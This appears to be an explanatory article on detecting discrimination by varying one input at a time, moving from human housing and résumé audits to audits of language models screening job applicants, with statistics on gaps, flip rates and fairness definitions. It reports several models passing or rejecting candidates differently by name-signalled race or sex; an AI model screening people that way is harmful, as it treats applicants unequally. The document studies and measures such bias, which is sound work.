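# Detecting AI Bias by Varying Inputs and Simulating Scenarios

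## How discrimination is tested by changing one thing at a time

Testing an AI system for bias by varying its inputs means running it on two cases that differ in one chosen respect, such as the name on a job application, and comparing the decisions. If software recommends an interview for Greg Baker and rejects the same application under the name Jamal Jones, the name made the difference, provided the software would have given the same answer twice to an identical application. Social scientists developed this method to test landlords, estate agents and employers, decades before anyone used it on AI. Much of what AI auditors now do, and a fair part of what they argue about, comes from that work.

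### Why a gap between groups is not proof

Suppose an employer interviews 10 percent of its white applicants and 6 percent of its Black applicants. The employer may be discriminating by race, but the two groups may also differ in experience or in something researchers never thought to ask about. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, a 2004 study of hiring, Bertrand and Mullainathan explain why survey data cannot establish whether discrimination caused the gap. Employers see far more of a candidate than researchers do, so two workers who look alike in the data may look quite different to the person hiring. Any gap that remains after researchers adjust for schooling and experience could still come from something only the employer saw.

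Examining a single rejection more closely does not help much, because the employer considered this applicant only under her own name, and nobody observed what would have happened to the same application under another. That missing outcome is a *counterfactual*, meaning what the decision would have been if some feature of the case had been different. The employer may not know it either, or may not admit it. Occasionally a real change in practice makes the comparison possible. When orchestras began to hold blind auditions, for example, the economists Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse could compare how women fared before and after. Such cases are rare, so researchers mostly have to create the comparison themselves.

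Testers want to vary a *protected attribute*, a characteristic such as race, sex or age that certain decisions legally or ethically must not depend on. Because they can't change an applicant's race itself, they change a *cue*, a part of the application that signals the attribute, such as a name, a pronoun or a dialect. A *proxy*, such as a postcode, is any feature that carries information about a protected attribute, whether or not anyone intended it to.

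US law separates two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* is treating people differently because of a protected attribute. *Disparate impact* is an unjustified adverse effect on a protected group from a rule that need not mention the attribute at all. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, a hiring experiment that Kline, Rose and Walters published in 2022, gives an example of each from the 2019 docket of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law on job discrimination. The agency sued a retail chain for disparate treatment after employees at two shops told a man that the company did not consider men for sales jobs. It also sued a trucking firm, alleging that the firm's physical abilities test had a disparate impact on women. An employer who treats a group worse is typically engaged in disparate treatment whether the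 motive is dislike or merely a guess that its members are less productive. Tests with matched applicants detect this kind of discrimination.

### Testers in pairs

The oldest version of the method uses real people who pose as applicants. Two testers, alike except for race, inquire separately about the same home and record what happens. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has sponsored a nationwide study of this kind about once a decade since 1977. *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013) reports on the fourth study, which included 8,047 paired tests in 28 metropolitan areas, according to HUD. Each pair consisted of a white tester and a Black, Hispanic or Asian tester of the same sex and similar age, and both presented finances that clearly qualified them for the home.

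In one test, an agent showed a white tester the two-bedroom apartment he had asked about and a one-bedroom as well. Two hours later, his Hispanic partner came to the same office and was told that nothing was available. Both apartments may have been rented in the meantime, an explanation that researchers can rule out with thousands of pairs but not with one. Turner and colleagues found that agents seldom refused anyone an appointment, but Black renters then learned of 11.4 percent fewer available units than their white partners and saw 4.2 percent fewer. The gaps were wider among buyers, with Black testers learning of 17.0 percent fewer homes and Asian testers 15.5 percent fewer, though Hispanic buyers fared about as well as white ones. Coders also judged each tester's apparent ethnicity from name, recorded speech and a photograph, and testers who were readily identifiable as belonging to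 a minority met more discrimination than those who might pass for white.

Pairs of testers have also posed as would-be mortgage borrowers, with matched incomes and debts, to compare what lenders tell each of them.

A test of this kind ends soon after the first inquiry, so it cannot detect what happens when people submit an application, negotiate a lease or look for a mortgage. Turner and colleagues think their figures understate discrimination, partly for that reason and partly because their testers were unusually well qualified. Bertrand and Mullainathan, drawing on criticisms by the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman, describe more basic problems with using people as testers. Even if researchers match two actors on height, dress and accent and train them for days, the two will still differ in ways an employer might notice. The actors also know what the study is for, and someone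 who expects discrimination may behave in ways that help them find it. Actors are expensive too, so studies use few pairs, and a single mismatched pair can swing the result.

### Fictitious applications

Written applications avoid most of this. In a *correspondence audit*, researchers send invented applications to real employers or landlords and vary the cue in them. British researchers had used this method since about 1970. Bertrand and Mullainathan made it famous in the United States by answering newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002.

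The researchers started with real résumés from job-search websites, removed the names and contact details, and moved Boston careers to Chicago and Chicago careers to Boston. For each advertisement, they usually chose two stronger and two weaker résumés, then randomly assigned a distinctively African-American name to one of each pair. The names came from Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979. The researchers asked 30 members of the public about each name and dropped names that people did not associate with the intended race. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, for example, because many people did not perceive them as Black names, although the birth records showed that they were disproportionately Black.

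Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 résumés in response to 1,323 job advertisements. Résumés with white names had a callback rate of 9.65 percent, compared with 6.45 percent for those with African-American names. The difference was 3.20 percentage points, which made the rate for white names about 50 percent higher. They estimated that a white name increased the chance of a callback as much as eight more years of experience would. Stronger résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent for white names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent for African-American names, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

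The same data look less dramatic when counted by advertisement. About 88 percent of employers treated the two groups equally, mostly because 83 percent called nobody. Employers favored white applicants in 8.4 percent of the advertisements and African-American applicants in 3.5 percent. In almost any such study, some pairs differ in the opposite direction from the general trend, so an auditor who counted only the cases that went one way would badly overstate the bias.

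The design has limits that also apply to later audits, including audits of AI. It measures callbacks rather than job offers. Some employers may not notice the name, and most African-Americans do not have a name as distinctive as Lakisha. A name can also suggest social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little relation between callbacks and the average education of mothers who chose each name, so class is an unlikely explanation of their result, though still a possible one.

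Kline and colleagues repeated the experiment on a much larger scale, this time to find out which companies discriminate. They applied for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US employers, sampling up to 125 vacancies per company, each in a different county. They planned to send each vacancy four pairs of applications, with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name in each pair. Software filled in most of the forms. In all, they sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 jobs and recorded whether the employer tried to contact the applicant within 30 days.

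Later papers quote different gaps for this study. In the original, employers contacted 25.1 percent of white-named applicants and 23.0 percent of Black-named ones, a raw difference of 2.0 points when calculated from the unrounded rates. The article's main estimate is 2.1 points, rounded from 2.05, after adjusting for the other randomized details, the region and the wave of the experiment. The average gap is 1.9 points when each company has equal weight, however many applications it received, and five companies that contacted almost nobody are excluded.

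*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), an audit of language models on the same pattern, instead cites a gap of 1.6 points among applicants to the same employer and occupation, but the figure to use is 2.1. In the original study, 1.6 is the Black-white gap for one baseline kind of applicant (a man under 40 with no associate degree, among other things) and also one estimate of how widely the gap varies from company to company. A gap of 1.6 after controlling for the employer would be strange anyway. Nearly every vacancy received equal numbers of Black and white names, so the overall gap already compares applicants to the same employer, and the control should hardly change it.

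Companies differed widely around the average. The fifth of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for 46 percent of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, and expected to be wrong about roughly one of them. The average gap between men and women was almost exactly zero, because some companies favored men, others favored women, and the two effects cancelled out. A test that pools many decision-makers can therefore miss substantial bias when it runs in opposite directions.

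### When the decision-maker is software

Kline and colleagues could judge individual companies because they had tested each one an average of about 770 times. Sending the applications took 13 months, with a pause for the pandemic, and they spaced the pairs a day or two apart so that employers would not notice the test. An auditor testing software avoids nearly all of this labor and can submit the same case thousands of times in an afternoon, at little cost.

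Testing a program also allows a cleaner comparison than testing an employer. An employer would notice the same résumé arriving under two names, so human audits rely on chance to even out the other differences between applications. Kline and colleagues drew work histories and schools at random, so their two groups were alike only on average. If a program keeps no record of earlier requests, an auditor can give it the same résumé twice, changing only the name. This is a *paired test* in the strict sense, a comparison of the decisions on two inputs that differ in only one chosen way.

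An auditor can do all of this with *black-box access*, which means submitting inputs and reading outputs without seeing the system's code, training data or weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Correspondence auditors had only this kind of access to employers, which is one reason the method carried over so easily.

The term "AI decision-maker" covers two different kinds of system. One is a *scoring model*, which computes a number from a fixed list of fields, such as income, years in the current job and missed payments. A lender or employer then sets the cut-off. The same fields usually produce the same score. If none of the fields records race or sex, a tester can't change either directly and can vary only proxies for them.

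A language model generates text in response to text, and it makes decisions only when a prompt tells it to, so an auditor tests the model and the prompt together. Any names and pronouns in the document become part of the model's input, even if nobody wanted them considered. The model's answer may also vary between runs, depending on a setting called temperature, which controls how random its word choice is.

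Gao and colleagues applied the design used on human employers to 14 language models. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to one applicant at a time, with temperature at zero. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applications for 6,006 real job postings, with names taken from the two American experiments. Together the models made some 670,000 decisions on race alone, eight times the number of applications Kline and colleagues sent. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, answered yes to white names 2.12 percentage points more often. This is practically the same as the correct human gap of 2.1 points, although Gao and colleagues describe it as larger. Of the 13 newer models, nine favored Black names by statistically significant margins of up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap.

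These tests are still artificial, because no company had used that prompt and the models received only a short structured profile of each applicant. The employers in the field experiments were filling real vacancies. Some of them may also have used screening software, since 83 of the 108 companies ran their hiring sites through outside platforms, some of which offer automated screening. The racial gap varied little between platforms, and Kline and colleagues concluded that screening algorithms were unlikely to explain the differences between companies.

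### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The other common way to look for bias is to compare outcomes for real applicants without changing any inputs. The usual measure is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the rates are 0.50 and 0.40, and the impact ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8.

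That ratio of 0.8 is exactly the threshold of the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). Under the rule, US enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate of "less than four-fifths" of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A ratio of exactly 0.8 does not breach the rule, but if the employer had selected 39 women, the ratio would be 0.78, which does. Raghavan and Kim (2026) give the example of a benefit that goes to 67 percent of Black applicants and 90 percent of white ones, for a ratio of 74 percent. They note that many efforts to make algorithms fair refer to the rule as a measure of legal compliance. The rule is a rule of thumb, and its official standing is uncertain. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on inadvertent discrimination in hiring had gone to the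 White House for review. That description fits the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

The four-fifths ratio is only loosely tied to disparate treatment, as the two hiring experiments show. Bertrand and Mullainathan's callback rates give a ratio of 6.45 / 9.65, or 0.67, which is well below the 0.8 threshold. The rates from Kline and colleagues give 23.0 / 25.1, or 0.92, which passes. But the second experiment also assigned names at random, and chance cannot plausibly explain its gap in callbacks, so an employer can pass the four-fifths test and still treat applicants worse because of their race.

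With real applicants, the two approaches can give opposite results. For example, screening software might ignore name and sex but reject anyone who has spent more than a year out of work. If more of the women in the pool have taken time off to raise children, it might select 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.7. An auditor who swaps "Emily" for "Greg" on every application will find that no decision changes, because the swap leaves the career break in place. Whether the rule is unlawful then depends on whether the employer can justify it, which neither measurement can establish.

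Software could mark down every application with a woman's name and still select 50 women and 50 men, with an impact ratio of 1.0, if the women who applied were better qualified than the men. Swapping the names would reveal the bias, because some of the rejected women would have been selected as men. Selection rates depend on who applied, and they reflect every way a group can be disadvantaged, including differences that arose long before anyone applied. A paired test keeps the applicant the same and isolates the effect of the one thing the tester changed.

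## The paired test and its statistics

The résumé audit by Gao and colleagues is simple enough to follow from start to finish, and they published enough counts for a reader to check most of the arithmetic. They skipped some steps that other auditors take, and the same counts show why those steps matter.

### Building the pairs

Gao and colleagues drew entry-level US job postings from the data company Revelio Labs, choosing them so that the mix of companies matched the one in the field experiment by Kline and colleagues. For each posting they invented four pairs of candidates. The candidates in each pair had the same schools, grades, past employers, age and sex, and differed only in their first and last names, one distinctively Black and one distinctively white. The 6,006 postings produced 24,024 pairs, or 48,048 decisions per model.

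Each decision came from a separate request, so the model never saw the other member of the pair. The prompt began with an instruction to act as a hiring manager, in which "yes" meant a phone screen. Next came the job posting, cut down to company, job title, location and date, and then the candidate's details as a list of labeled fields. Gao and colleagues switched off the hidden reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5 models can do before they answer. Software took the first "yes" or "no" in each reply and discarded replies that contained neither.

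The test for sex bias expanded each pair into four candidates: a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. Comparing men with women of the same race gives 48,048 pairs per model.

### From answers to a gap

Each pair has four possible outcomes. GPT-3.5-turbo passed 91 percent of all candidates, which means it passed both members of roughly 21,200 pairs and rejected both members of roughly 1,500. In 953 pairs it passed only the white-named candidate, and in 443 only the Black-named one. These 1,396 pairs, whose members received different decisions, are called *discordant pairs*.

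Call the number of pairs in which both candidates passed *a*, the number in which only the white-named candidate passed *b*, the number in which only the Black-named candidate passed *c*, and the total *n*. The pass rate is (a + b)/n for white names and (a + c)/n for Black names. Subtracting one from the other removes *a*:

gap = (b − c)/n = (953 − 443)/24,024 = 510/24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

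Pairs in which both candidates passed or both failed affect the two pass rates equally, so only discordant pairs, in which one candidate passed and the other failed, can make the rates differ.

Chance could also produce some imbalance between 953 and 443. The usual check is *McNemar's test*, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. If the name made no difference on average, each discordant pair would be equally likely to fall either way, like a coin toss. In 1,396 tosses one expects 698 heads, give or take about 19, and 953 is more than 13 times that margin away. The version that Gao and colleagues use turns this into a single number:

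χ² = (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c) = (510 − 1)²/1,396 ≈ 186

If there were no real difference, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5 percent of the time, so a value of 186 is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the statistic does not measure the size of the bias. The same counts of 953 and 443 in a sample of 2,400 pairs would also give 186, but the gap would be 21 percentage points.

Subtracting 1 in the formula is a "continuity correction", which statisticians now advise against. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions of the test and advised against the corrected one because it misses too many real differences. In one of their examples, a medical study of 21 children, eight changed status after treatment, seven in one direction and one in the other. The probability of a result at least that lopsided by chance (the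 *p-value*) is 0.034 without the correction and 0.077 with it, so only the uncorrected result falls below the customary 0.05 threshold. With 1,396 discordant pairs, the correction hardly matters, lowering the statistic from 186.3 to 185.6.

Pairing also makes an audit far more precise. Google's Gemma-4-31B passed about half of the candidates and gave both members of a pair the same answer almost 98 percent of the time. Its gap of 0.67 points in favor of Black names has a *standard error* (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of about 0.10 points. If Gao and colleagues had sent the Black and white names with unrelated résumés, the standard error would have been about 0.46 points, too large to distinguish the gap from chance. They would have needed about 20 times as many applications to reach the same precision.

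### The average gap and the flip rate

The *flip rate* is the share of pairs that are discordant in either direction. For GPT-3.5-turbo, it is 1,396/24,024, or 5.8 percent. In the following table, the counts and gaps come from Gao and colleagues, and the flip rates are calculated from the counts. A plus sign means the model favored white or male names.

| Model | Only white name passed | Only Black name passed | Race gap (points) | Flip rate, race (%) | Sex gap (points) |
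|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 5.8 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 | 9.5 | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | 3.8 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 15.2 | −0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 404 | 571 | −0.70 | 4.1 | −0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 428 | 467 | −0.16 | 3.7 | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 | 8.1 | −0.03 |
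| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | 11.7 | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 | 9.2 | −2.12 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 786 | 881 | −0.40 | 6.9 | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 543 | 792 | −1.04 | 5.6 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | 7.4 | +0.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | 2.3 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | 5.9 | −0.67 |

The gap depends on *b* minus *c* and the flip rate on *b* plus *c*, so the gap can be zero while the flip rate is large. For example, a model might judge 1,000 pairs, passing only the white-named candidate in 100 of them and only the Black-named candidate in another 100. The gap is zero and McNemar's test finds no significant difference, but the two names got different answers in 200 pairs. The model may favor white names for office jobs and Black names for warehouse jobs, and an auditor who splits the results by job will then find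 two real biases. Or there may be no pattern, and the name changes close decisions in no consistent direction.

The average in either case is unlikely to satisfy a rejected candidate. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) makes this point about legal challenges, where candidates contest their own rejections and a group average does not tell them which factors decided their case.

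Two real models in the table resemble the invented one. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-oss-120b have the same race gap, a surplus of 39 pairs in favor of Black names, which is small enough to be due to chance. But GPT-oss-120b gave different answers to the two names in 2,803 pairs, compared with 895 for Llama-3.3-70B.

Housing researchers have argued over a similar choice for decades. Their "net" measure subtracts the tests that favored the minority tester from those that favored the white tester, while their "gross" measure counts only the tests that favored the white tester. In *Housing Discrimination Among Available Housing Units in 2012*, Pitingolo and Ross (2015) report that the gross figure in the 2012 national study was often 30 to 40 points higher than the net figure for some outcomes involving the number of homes buyers were offered or shown. They prefer the net measure because the gross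 one could be large even if nobody discriminated.

### Separating bias from noise

The same objection applies to flip rates. If a language model rejects Jamal and passes Greg, it might also have rejected Greg on a second try. An auditor can check by submitting identical inputs repeatedly and counting how often the answers differ. In a 2002 pilot, housing researchers took a similar approach by sending three testers to each agent, two of them of the same race, and using differences in how the agent treated those two as a measure of chance.

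Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, ran a medical AI agent ten times on each of 16 invented cases, changing nothing between runs. Two identical runs led to different actions in 8.7 percent of comparisons, so an auditor who swaps the patient's race and finds that the action changes in 8 percent of comparisons may have measured only noise. The rate was 2.2 percent for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9 percent for urging caution with a controlled drug, a decision for which the agent had no stated criteria. Across six models the overall rate ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent, with no visible relation to model size or developer, so an auditor cannot use one model's rate as the baseline for another.

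A flip rate no higher than the baseline does not show that the model is unbiased either. Suppose a model says yes to a résumé with probability *p* under one name and *q* under the other. Two single answers, one under each name, will differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Bellibatlu and colleagues show that this equals the average of the two noise rates (the chance that two answers under the same name differ) plus the square of the bias, (p − q)². If *p* is 0.55 and *q* is 0.45, each name has a noise rate of 2 × 0.55 × 0.45, or 49.5 percent, and the flip rate between names is 50.5 percent, so a ten-point bias raises the flip rate by only one point. The average gap over many such résumés would be ten points, so auditors should use the gap to test for direction.

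Gao and colleagues did not repeat any runs, and they describe a model's decisions at temperature zero as deterministic. That holds for some models. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran four on their own computer at temperature zero, and three gave the same answer every time. But a model they used through a commercial service still gave different answers in 22 of 960 comparisons, or 2.3 percent. Gao and colleagues used this kind of service, so an unknown share of the flips in their table is probably noise. The gaps they report are more reliable, because where the name makes no difference, a random reversal is as likely to help one candidate as the other, so McNemar's test remains valid with one answer per résumé.

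A temperature of zero also changes the behavior under study, which is why Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. At zero, the model always gives the more probable answer. If "yes" has a probability of 0.90 for Greg and 0.70 for Jamal, both pass, and the test misses a 20-point difference. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, Greg always passes and Jamal is always rejected, though the difference is only 2 points. Miller recommends averaging several answers or, where the service reveals them, reading the probabilities directly. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026), a study of medical allocation, found that information about caregiving shifted the probabilities of DeepSeek V4 Flash more than any other combination of model and fact did. Yet it flipped only 19 percent of the decisions, because many had started too far from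 50 percent.

An auditor with a noise baseline can detect name effects that favor nobody on average. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million summaries of résumés, with each résumé shown under eight names and every version run twice. For all four models, summaries of the same résumé under two different names shared fewer words than two summaries under the same name, so the name had some effect. But average sentiment differed between groups by at most about 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. Nghiem and colleagues call this pattern "symmetric instability" and warn that audits of group averages may miss it.

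### Pairs that share a posting or a name

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but the four pairs for each posting share a company, a title and a city. If a model treated names differently only for jobs at banks, the four pairs for a bank posting would tend to flip together, and the 24,024 pairs would provide less evidence than the same number of independent pairs.

Gao and colleagues therefore resampled whole postings. They drew 6,006 postings at random from their sample, allowing repeats, recalculated the gap, and did this 2,000 times. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the middle 95 percent of the recalculated gaps ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points. The ordinary formula, which treats all pairs as independent, gives the same interval to two decimal places. Pairing had already removed much of the dependence between pairs from the same posting, since subtracting one candidate's result from the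 other's removes whatever made the posting easy or hard for both.

Miller found that standard errors on one reading test more than tripled once he accounted for many questions being about the same passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's estimate that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60 percent too small.

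Results can also cluster by name. Gao and colleagues reused a limited list of names across thousands of postings, and a model might react to one of them for reasons unrelated to race. Adding postings does not solve this, because the extra applications carry the same names. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five models on job applications, loans and emergency patients. Its analysis allowed for differences between individual names and was repeated with each name left out in turn. Gao and colleagues allowed only for shared postings, so their intervals may be somewhat too narrow for conclusions about Black and white names in general.

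### Testing fourteen models at once

With a 5 percent threshold, one unbiased model in 20 will, on average, look biased by chance. If all 14 models were unbiased and the tests independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be about 51 percent. The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so for 14 tests 0.05 becomes 0.0036.

Of the nine newer models that favored Black names at the ordinary threshold, seven still do after the correction. The two exceptions are Grok-4.1-fast, with a p-value of 0.019, and Gemini-2.5-flash, with 0.041. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap in favor of white names also remains significant by a wide margin. For sex, the article gives a corrected threshold of 0.005. Dividing 0.05 by 13 tests actually gives 0.0038, but the error doesn't change any result.

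Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm, which makes it strict when there are many tests. The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings that an auditor reports. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own threshold, which is 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests. The largest p-value that meets its threshold counts as a finding, along with every smaller one. Grok-4.1-fast has the ninth-smallest p-value of the 14, so its threshold is 0.05 × 9/14, or 0.032, and its p-value of 0.019 passes. Gemini-2.5-flash comes tenth, with a threshold of 0.036, and its p-value of 0.041 fails. Grok-4.1-fast therefore counts as biased under Benjamini-Hochberg but not under Bonferroni, and the choice between them depends on which kind of error the auditor would rather avoid.

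Either correction works only if it covers every comparison the auditor made. In the larger study in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, 17 models assessed patients in pain who differed only in race and sex, and Young and Matthews (2026) made 1,386 comparisons. None was significant after the correction, whereas without it about 69 would be expected to look significant at the 5 percent level even if no model had any bias.

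### What "no gap" can rule out

Four of the newer models showed no statistically significant race gap. They may treat the names alike, or the audit may have been too small to detect the difference. To tell which, one needs the *smallest detectable effect*, usually defined as the gap that an audit of a given size would detect 80 percent of the time. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses a common shortcut, which is to multiply the standard error by 2.8. An estimate must lie 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5 percent level, and the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors from zero for the estimate to reach that threshold 80 percent of the time.

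In the audit by Gao and colleagues, this is about 0.35 points for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.62 points for GPT-oss-120b, whose more frequent flips make its gap harder to estimate precisely. Smaller audits can miss much larger biases. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) typically tested 30 to 190 possible biases per model. They calculate that with 1,600 pairs, a fifth of them discordant, the smallest gap an auditor can detect is 3.1 points at the 5 percent threshold. Testing so many biases requires a threshold of roughly 0.1 percent, which raises the smallest detectable gap to 4.6 points. An audit of that size and flip rate would probably miss a gap like GPT-3.5-turbo's.

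Auditors can also check sensitivity directly with a *planted disparity*, a bias of known size that they add to the test data. When Vohra and Ravikiran planted a disparity of 0.50 in emergency rankings, their analysis estimated it at 0.48. When they planted a disparity of 0.10, the estimate was 0.08, with too much uncertainty to distinguish it from zero.

To show that a bias is negligible, an auditor needs a different test, called an *equivalence test*. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest gap that would be too small to matter. Two one-sided tests, one for each direction, then check whether the data rule out a gap larger than the margin. At the 5 percent level, this means checking whether the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely within the margin, as *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) explains.

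If the auditor had chosen a margin of half a point in either direction, Llama-3.3-70B would pass an equivalence test. Its interval, calculated from the published counts, runs from −0.37 to +0.04 points, so any bias in this setting is smaller than the margin. GPT-oss-120b would narrowly fail because its interval runs from −0.52 to +0.20, even though both models have the same gap of −0.16 and neither gap is statistically significant. Gao and colleagues set no margin and ran no equivalence tests, so their article establishes only that they found no statistically significant gap in these models.

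Choosing a margin means judging how large a disparity matters. Half a percentage point amounts to 5,000 phone screens among a million Black applicants. Auditors should also choose the margin before they see the results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* treats bounds calculated afterwards as statements about which effects the data exclude, not as proof of equivalence. Vohra and Ravikiran set their margins at the size of the disparities published in an earlier study. For rankings of job applicants, where the margin was 0.067 rank positions, they could exclude a penalty against Black names larger than 0.052. For loans and emergency patients, the smallest effects they could detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so they could have missed a penalty of the published size.

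One audit may support firm conclusions about some outcomes but not others. Young and Matthews could conclude that every difference in the models' pain ratings was smaller than one point on a ten-point scale. But in their first study, they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in decisions about opioids, and they report those results as "no detected difference, not proof of none".

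*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that with more than 11,000 paired trials, even an effect far too small to matter will register as a difference. Gemma-4-31B favored women by 0.18 points, a surplus of 87 pairs in 48,048. That gap is significant at the 5 percent level before correction, but its whole confidence interval fits inside a half-point margin.

### The 2023 model and its successors

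The one model that favored white names, GPT-3.5-turbo, was also the only one of the 13 tested for sex bias that significantly favored men, by 1.92 points. It rejected roughly 10 percent of Black-named candidates and 8 percent of white-named ones, so a Black name raised the risk of rejection by about a quarter. The race gap looks small when measured by pass rates, with an impact ratio of about 0.98, because the model passed 91 percent of candidates.

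Most of the newer models were biased in the opposite direction on sex as well as race. Ten of the 12 tested for sex bias favored women, and nine still did after correction. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap in the audit, 5.80 points in favor of women, but showed no significant race gap. Gao and colleagues object to gaps in either direction because a screener that favors any group fails to treat applicants equally.

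Gao and colleagues suggest that later stages of training, in which developers adjust how a model responds, first pushed models past neutrality and then back toward it. OpenAI's models fit that account, moving from +2.12 points to −0.61 in GPT-4o-mini and −0.14 in GPT-5.4-mini. But the researchers did not examine how these models were trained, and they tested only one model from 2023. They also report that race and sex gaps rise and fall together across models, and take this as a sign of a common cause. The correlation calculated from their table is only about 0.3, and it disappears without GPT-3.5-turbo.

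GPT-oss-120b passed 13 percent of candidates in the race test and 45 percent in the sex test, although both tests drew on the same bank of profiles. This difference needs explaining before anyone relies on these figures.

The audit also covers a narrow setting. The prompts gave a job title but no description of the work and no instructions from an employer about what to look for. The recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the panel are the smaller, cheaper versions, such as GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the results are weak evidence about those companies' largest models. The audit also switched reasoning off for the GPT-5 family and allowed only one-word replies, so it did not test what happens when a model reasons about an application before deciding. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran part of their own audit with reasoning switched on, for two models in one domain, the small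 advantage they had seen for Black names in ratings moved closer to zero.

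## What it means to change only race or gender

Gao and colleagues changed names and reported the result as a race gap. Other auditors edit a field marked "sex" or "race", and some try to work out how an applicant's whole record would differ if she had been a man. All of them could claim to have changed only the protected attribute, but the same software can pass one of these tests and fail another.

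Suppose a lender's software reads an application that gives a first name, a sex and an income. An auditor could ask three different things about it:

- Does the decision change if only the label changes? The auditor edits "female" to "male" and leaves the rest alone.
- Does it change if the cue changes? The auditor replaces "Emily" with "Greg", as in a correspondence audit.
- Does it change if everything that sex influences changes as well? If being a woman has lowered the applicant's pay, the auditor also raises her income to what she would have earned as a man.

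A program can easily edit a label such as sex in thousands of inputs to find cases where the edit alone reverses the decision. But a scoring model with no such field automatically passes this test, even if its other fields produce disparate impact. If an auditor swaps a cue to a person's sex instead, the result also depends on what else the cue suggests. Changing everything that sex influences first requires a theory of what those things are.

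### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, wrote a mathematical definition of fairness in which the effects of an attribute change along with the attribute. On their definition, a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. In symbols, a system is counterfactually fair if

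P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible output *y* and every value *a′* that the attribute could take.

*A* is the protected attribute, *a* is the applicant's actual value ("female") and *a′* is an alternative ("male"). *X* is the other recorded features, and *x* is this applicant's values for them. *U* is the unrecorded background factors, such as talent or luck, that nothing else in the model causes. Ŷ is the system's output, for example "approve". The subscript A←a′ means that the analyst sets the attribute to *a′* and lets the consequences follow. *P* is a probability, and the vertical bar means "given that". Both sides of the equation start from the same facts about the same woman. The left side is the probability of a given decision with her sex as it is, and the right side is the probability of the same decision with her sex set to male.

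To calculate the right side, an analyst needs a *causal model*, a set of equations for how each feature depends on the others and on the background factors. Kusner and colleagues use a three-step method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The analyst first infers the person's background factors from the recorded facts (*abduction*), then sets the attribute to its new value (*action*), and finally runs the equations to find the features the person would then have had (*prediction*).

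Suppose a lender approves applicants with incomes of at least 50, in thousands, and ignores sex. It rejects a woman who earns 46. Changing only her recorded sex doesn't change the decision, because her income is still 46. Now suppose that in the causal model, a man's income is *U* and a woman's is *U* − 6. Abduction gives 46 = *U* − 6, so her *U* is 52. Action sets her sex to male, and prediction gives an income of 52, which the lender would approve. The lender's rule is therefore not counterfactually fair to her, even though it never uses her sex.

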